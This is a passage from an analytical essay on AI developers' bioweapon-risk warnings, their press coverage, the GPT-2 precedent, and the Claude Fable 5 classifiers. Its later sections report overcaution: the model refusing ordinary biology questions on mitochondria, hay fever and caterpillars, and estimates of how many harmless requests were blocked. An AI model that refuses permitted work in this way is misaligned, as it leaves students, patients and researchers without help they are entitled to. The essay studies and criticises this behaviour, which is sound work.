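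The finding about probabilities is harder to apply. Neither company gave a probability with its 2025 designations, so readers had to guess how worried to be by "we cannot rule it out". Weather forecasters can check a 20% chance of frost against thousands of past nights, but developers have no comparable record for bioweapons. A range with an explanation, such as "between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 a year", would probably be more honest than a single figure and more informative than the companies' wording.

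### From qualified statements to headlines

Most people learn of these warnings through the press, where the qualifications can disappear. OpenAI wrote that it had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could meaningfully help a novice, but according to the headline of Nolan's Fortune report, the system "has the ability to aid dangerous bioweapon development". The headline of Perrigo's report on Opus 4 accurately mentioned only "stricter safeguards". Company staff shared responsibility for the exaggeration. OpenAI's Boaz Barak had called the risk "very real", and Anthropic's Jared Kaplan had talked about synthesising something like COVID.

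The coverage of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 instead exaggerated how often users' questions went unanswered. A typical headline was The News International's *Why Anthropic’s Mythos-class Claude Fable 5 refuses to answer basic biology questions* (2026). When a classifier flagged a question, Anthropic's system passed it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which often answered it. La Opinión's *Claude Fable 5 no responderá preguntas de biología básica* (2026) explains this arrangement, although its headline also says that Fable 5 won't answer.

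It is unclear whether any of this has reduced trust. No published survey seems to have measured belief in developers' biological warnings before and after the 2025 designations. The policy evidence is mixed. David Sacks dismissed Anthropic's warnings while he was advising the White House, but in June 2026 the US government took the danger seriously enough to restrict foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 on national security grounds. That order was mainly about cyberattacks, so it is weak evidence about biology. The anonymous biologist on Cremieux's blog thought Anthropic was partly to blame for the order, since Amodei had just compared advanced AI to nuclear weapons. If so, the company's problem was that officials believed its warnings too readily.

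Fear of looking foolish can also stop people from giving warnings that others need. In *Crying wolf*, Caviola, Coleman and colleagues (2024) ran ten studies with 5,342 participants, including AI researchers. They found that people hesitate to warn of unlikely but very large risks because they expect to be called alarmist if nothing happens. People were more reluctant when they were the only one giving the warning and when the risk was speculative, which is roughly the position Anthropic was in when it activated ASL-3. Caviola and colleagues suggest letting experts warn anonymously, but a company can't warn anonymously about its own product. A company that benefits from looking careful may also be less hesitant than an individual.

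### GPT-2 as a precedent

Critics usually cite GPT-2 as the original false alarm. OpenAI announced this language model in February 2019 but released only a small version, saying it worried that people would use the full one to produce fake news, impersonate others and automate spam. It called the decision an experiment, said it wasn't sure the decision was right and acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the model. The Guardian wrote in its headline that the model might be "too dangerous to release", and most people remember the episode by that phrase, though OpenAI did not claim that the model was too dangerous ever to release.

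OpenAI released larger versions in May and August 2019 and the full model that November. By then it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Withholding the full model hadn't stopped others from building one of the same size. In August, two recent graduates of Brown University released theirs, which they had trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing.

The feared widespread misuse of GPT-2 didn't follow its release, and critics infer that OpenAI misjudged the danger and that people should discount later warnings from the same industry. Defenders reply that OpenAI had described misuse as a possibility, and that it delayed the model by nine months, which did little harm, and used the time to look for misuse. They can add that people later used language models for spam and propaganda, but those models were much better, so their misuse doesn't show that GPT-2 itself was dangerous.

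OpenAI handled its GPT-2 precaution better than Anthropic handled the ASL-3 designation in one respect. OpenAI looked for harm, found little and ended the precaution, whereas Anthropic left Opus 4's provisional status unresolved.

The episode did lasting damage to OpenAI's reputation among some critics. Martin Casado was still citing it to argue against AI regulation five years later. But it didn't make governments ignore later warnings. In November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration, which recognised that the most capable AI models could cause catastrophic harm.

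### What Claude Fable 5 would not answer

Safeguards do more direct harm when they block legitimate work, and Fable 5 is the clearest case. Spider's Web's *Najpotężniejsze AI na świecie nie chce mówić o katarze* (2026) reports on a test by the news site The Verge shortly after the model's launch on 9 June. Fable 5 wouldn't answer questions about cell membranes, mitochondria, hay fever, asthma drugs, antibiotic resistance or how mRNA vaccines work, though it did answer questions about DNA and cancer. It also explained what TNT is and how armies have used chlorine as a weapon, so the excessive caution was mostly limited to biology.

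Anthropic spokeswoman Paruul Maheshwary told The Verge that the company had chosen overly conservative safeguards so it could offer the model widely without further delay. Dianne Penn, a product executive at Anthropic, said the system would err towards caution and divert some legitimate questions, according to La Opinión.

The complaints resumed on 1 July, when Fable 5 returned after the government restrictions. NDTV Profit's *Claude Fable 5 AI Model Refuses To Explain Caterpillar Metamorphosis Into Butterfly* (2026) collected some of them from X. The immunologist Derya Unutmaz posted a screenshot in which Fable 5 appeared to refuse a request for the top ten unanswered questions in cancer research, and wrote that he'd had enough of "these nonsense safeguards". Another user wrote that Anthropic seemed to want people "afraid instead of empowered". A third, posting as HealthRanger, invited people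 to ask his own AI about vaccines and "natural cures" instead. People who post complaints aren't a fair sample of users, but the last post shows that someone whose health question is blocked may go to a worse source, a danger that an average wouldn't show.

These blocks resemble the fable more than the designations do, because a user who asks about caterpillars and sees a safety notice has personally experienced a false alarm and knows it was false. Anthropic explained in the notice that the safeguards were "intentionally broad right now" and might flag safe work. Such an explanation could make people more tolerant, but judging by the reaction on X, it didn't satisfy everyone.

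How much a user loses depends on the question. A schoolchild who asks about mitochondria gets a good answer from Opus 4.8. A researcher with a hard problem loses the stronger model's extra ability, which may be what they were paying for. The biologist on Cremieux's blog feared something worse, that if every new model had the same safeguards, people could be blocked from asking about their own health or coursework.

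### How many requests the safeguards wrongly block

Anthropic has published error rates for its classifiers, though not for Fable 5 at launch. *Constitutional Classifiers*, a paper from early 2025, reported that an improved version increased refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%. A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* reported a system with much lower computing costs that refused 0.05% of real traffic. Amodei's figure of close to 5% of running costs for some models also suggests that the classifiers' computing costs have fallen.

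Biologists can face frequent refusals even when the average rate is low. If biology made up 1% of all conversations and every extra refusal fell there, an overall rate of 0.38% would mean that the system refused 38% of biology conversations, and a rate of 0.05% would mean 5%. Developers could make the effect on these users much clearer by publishing separate rates for biology students, doctors and laboratory researchers.

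Nearly all the people a classifier blocks will be innocent, because attackers are rare. If one biology question in a million comes from someone planning an attack, and the classifier catches that one but wrongly blocks 1% of the rest, it blocks about 10,000 harmless questions for each dangerous one. La Opinión described Anthropic as preferring to block a hundred legitimate questions rather than let one harmful one through, but the ratio could be far higher. If each wrong block wastes a minute of someone's time, worth $30 an hour, 10,000 wrong blocks cost about $5,000. That is a cheap way to stop a real attack, but the money is wasted if the model couldn't have helped the attacker.

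Anthropic loosened the classifiers about two months after the launch. Punto Informatico's *Fable 5* reports that the company rewrote the rules for its biology classifier, asked experts to comment on the changes and updated the training data. The new version was meant to help people interpret laboratory results, understand symptoms and study biology, and to better support health workers in clinical tasks. The system still diverts questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design.

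The well-known 85% figure for this change is ambiguous. According to Punto Informatico, the new classifier blocks 85% fewer harmless questions. Constantin reported that total biology blocks fell by about 85%. If Constantin's version is right and Anthropic didn't let through anything dangerous, then at least 85% of the questions it blocked at launch were harmless.

Fable 5.2 blocked about 40% fewer biology requests than Fable 5.1. If Fable 5.1 blocked as many as Fable 5 did after the August change, Fable 5.2 blocked about 9% as many as Fable 5 did at launch. The drop helps users but weakens Anthropic's defence of the original safeguards. The company could say that the alternative in June was to release the model later, and that an over-cautious Fable 5 was more useful than none. Critics can answer that if two months of work removed most of the wrong blocks, Anthropic could have done more of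 that work before the launch.

### Access for researchers

Virologists and toxicologists benefit least from these changes, because their ordinary work resembles what the classifiers are designed to detect. Anthropic and OpenAI planned to give vetted organisations more access. Anthropic also offers a more limited group access to Mythos 5, which uses the same underlying model as Fable 5 but with some safeguards lifted.

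Vetting users is a sensible way to limit how much useful work safeguards block, since a known laboratory is much less likely to be planning an attack than an anonymous account. It works best for large institutions with staff to handle the application. A student, an independent scientist or a small laboratory in a poorer country may find it harder to qualify, and someone exploring a new idea may not know in advance that they will need access. Vetting also doesn't remove the risk, because a trained scientist at a respectable institution could still misuse the access.

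Neither company appears to have published how many researchers apply, how many it rejects or how long they wait. Without those figures, outsiders can't tell whether the schemes have largely solved the problem for most working biologists or for only a few.
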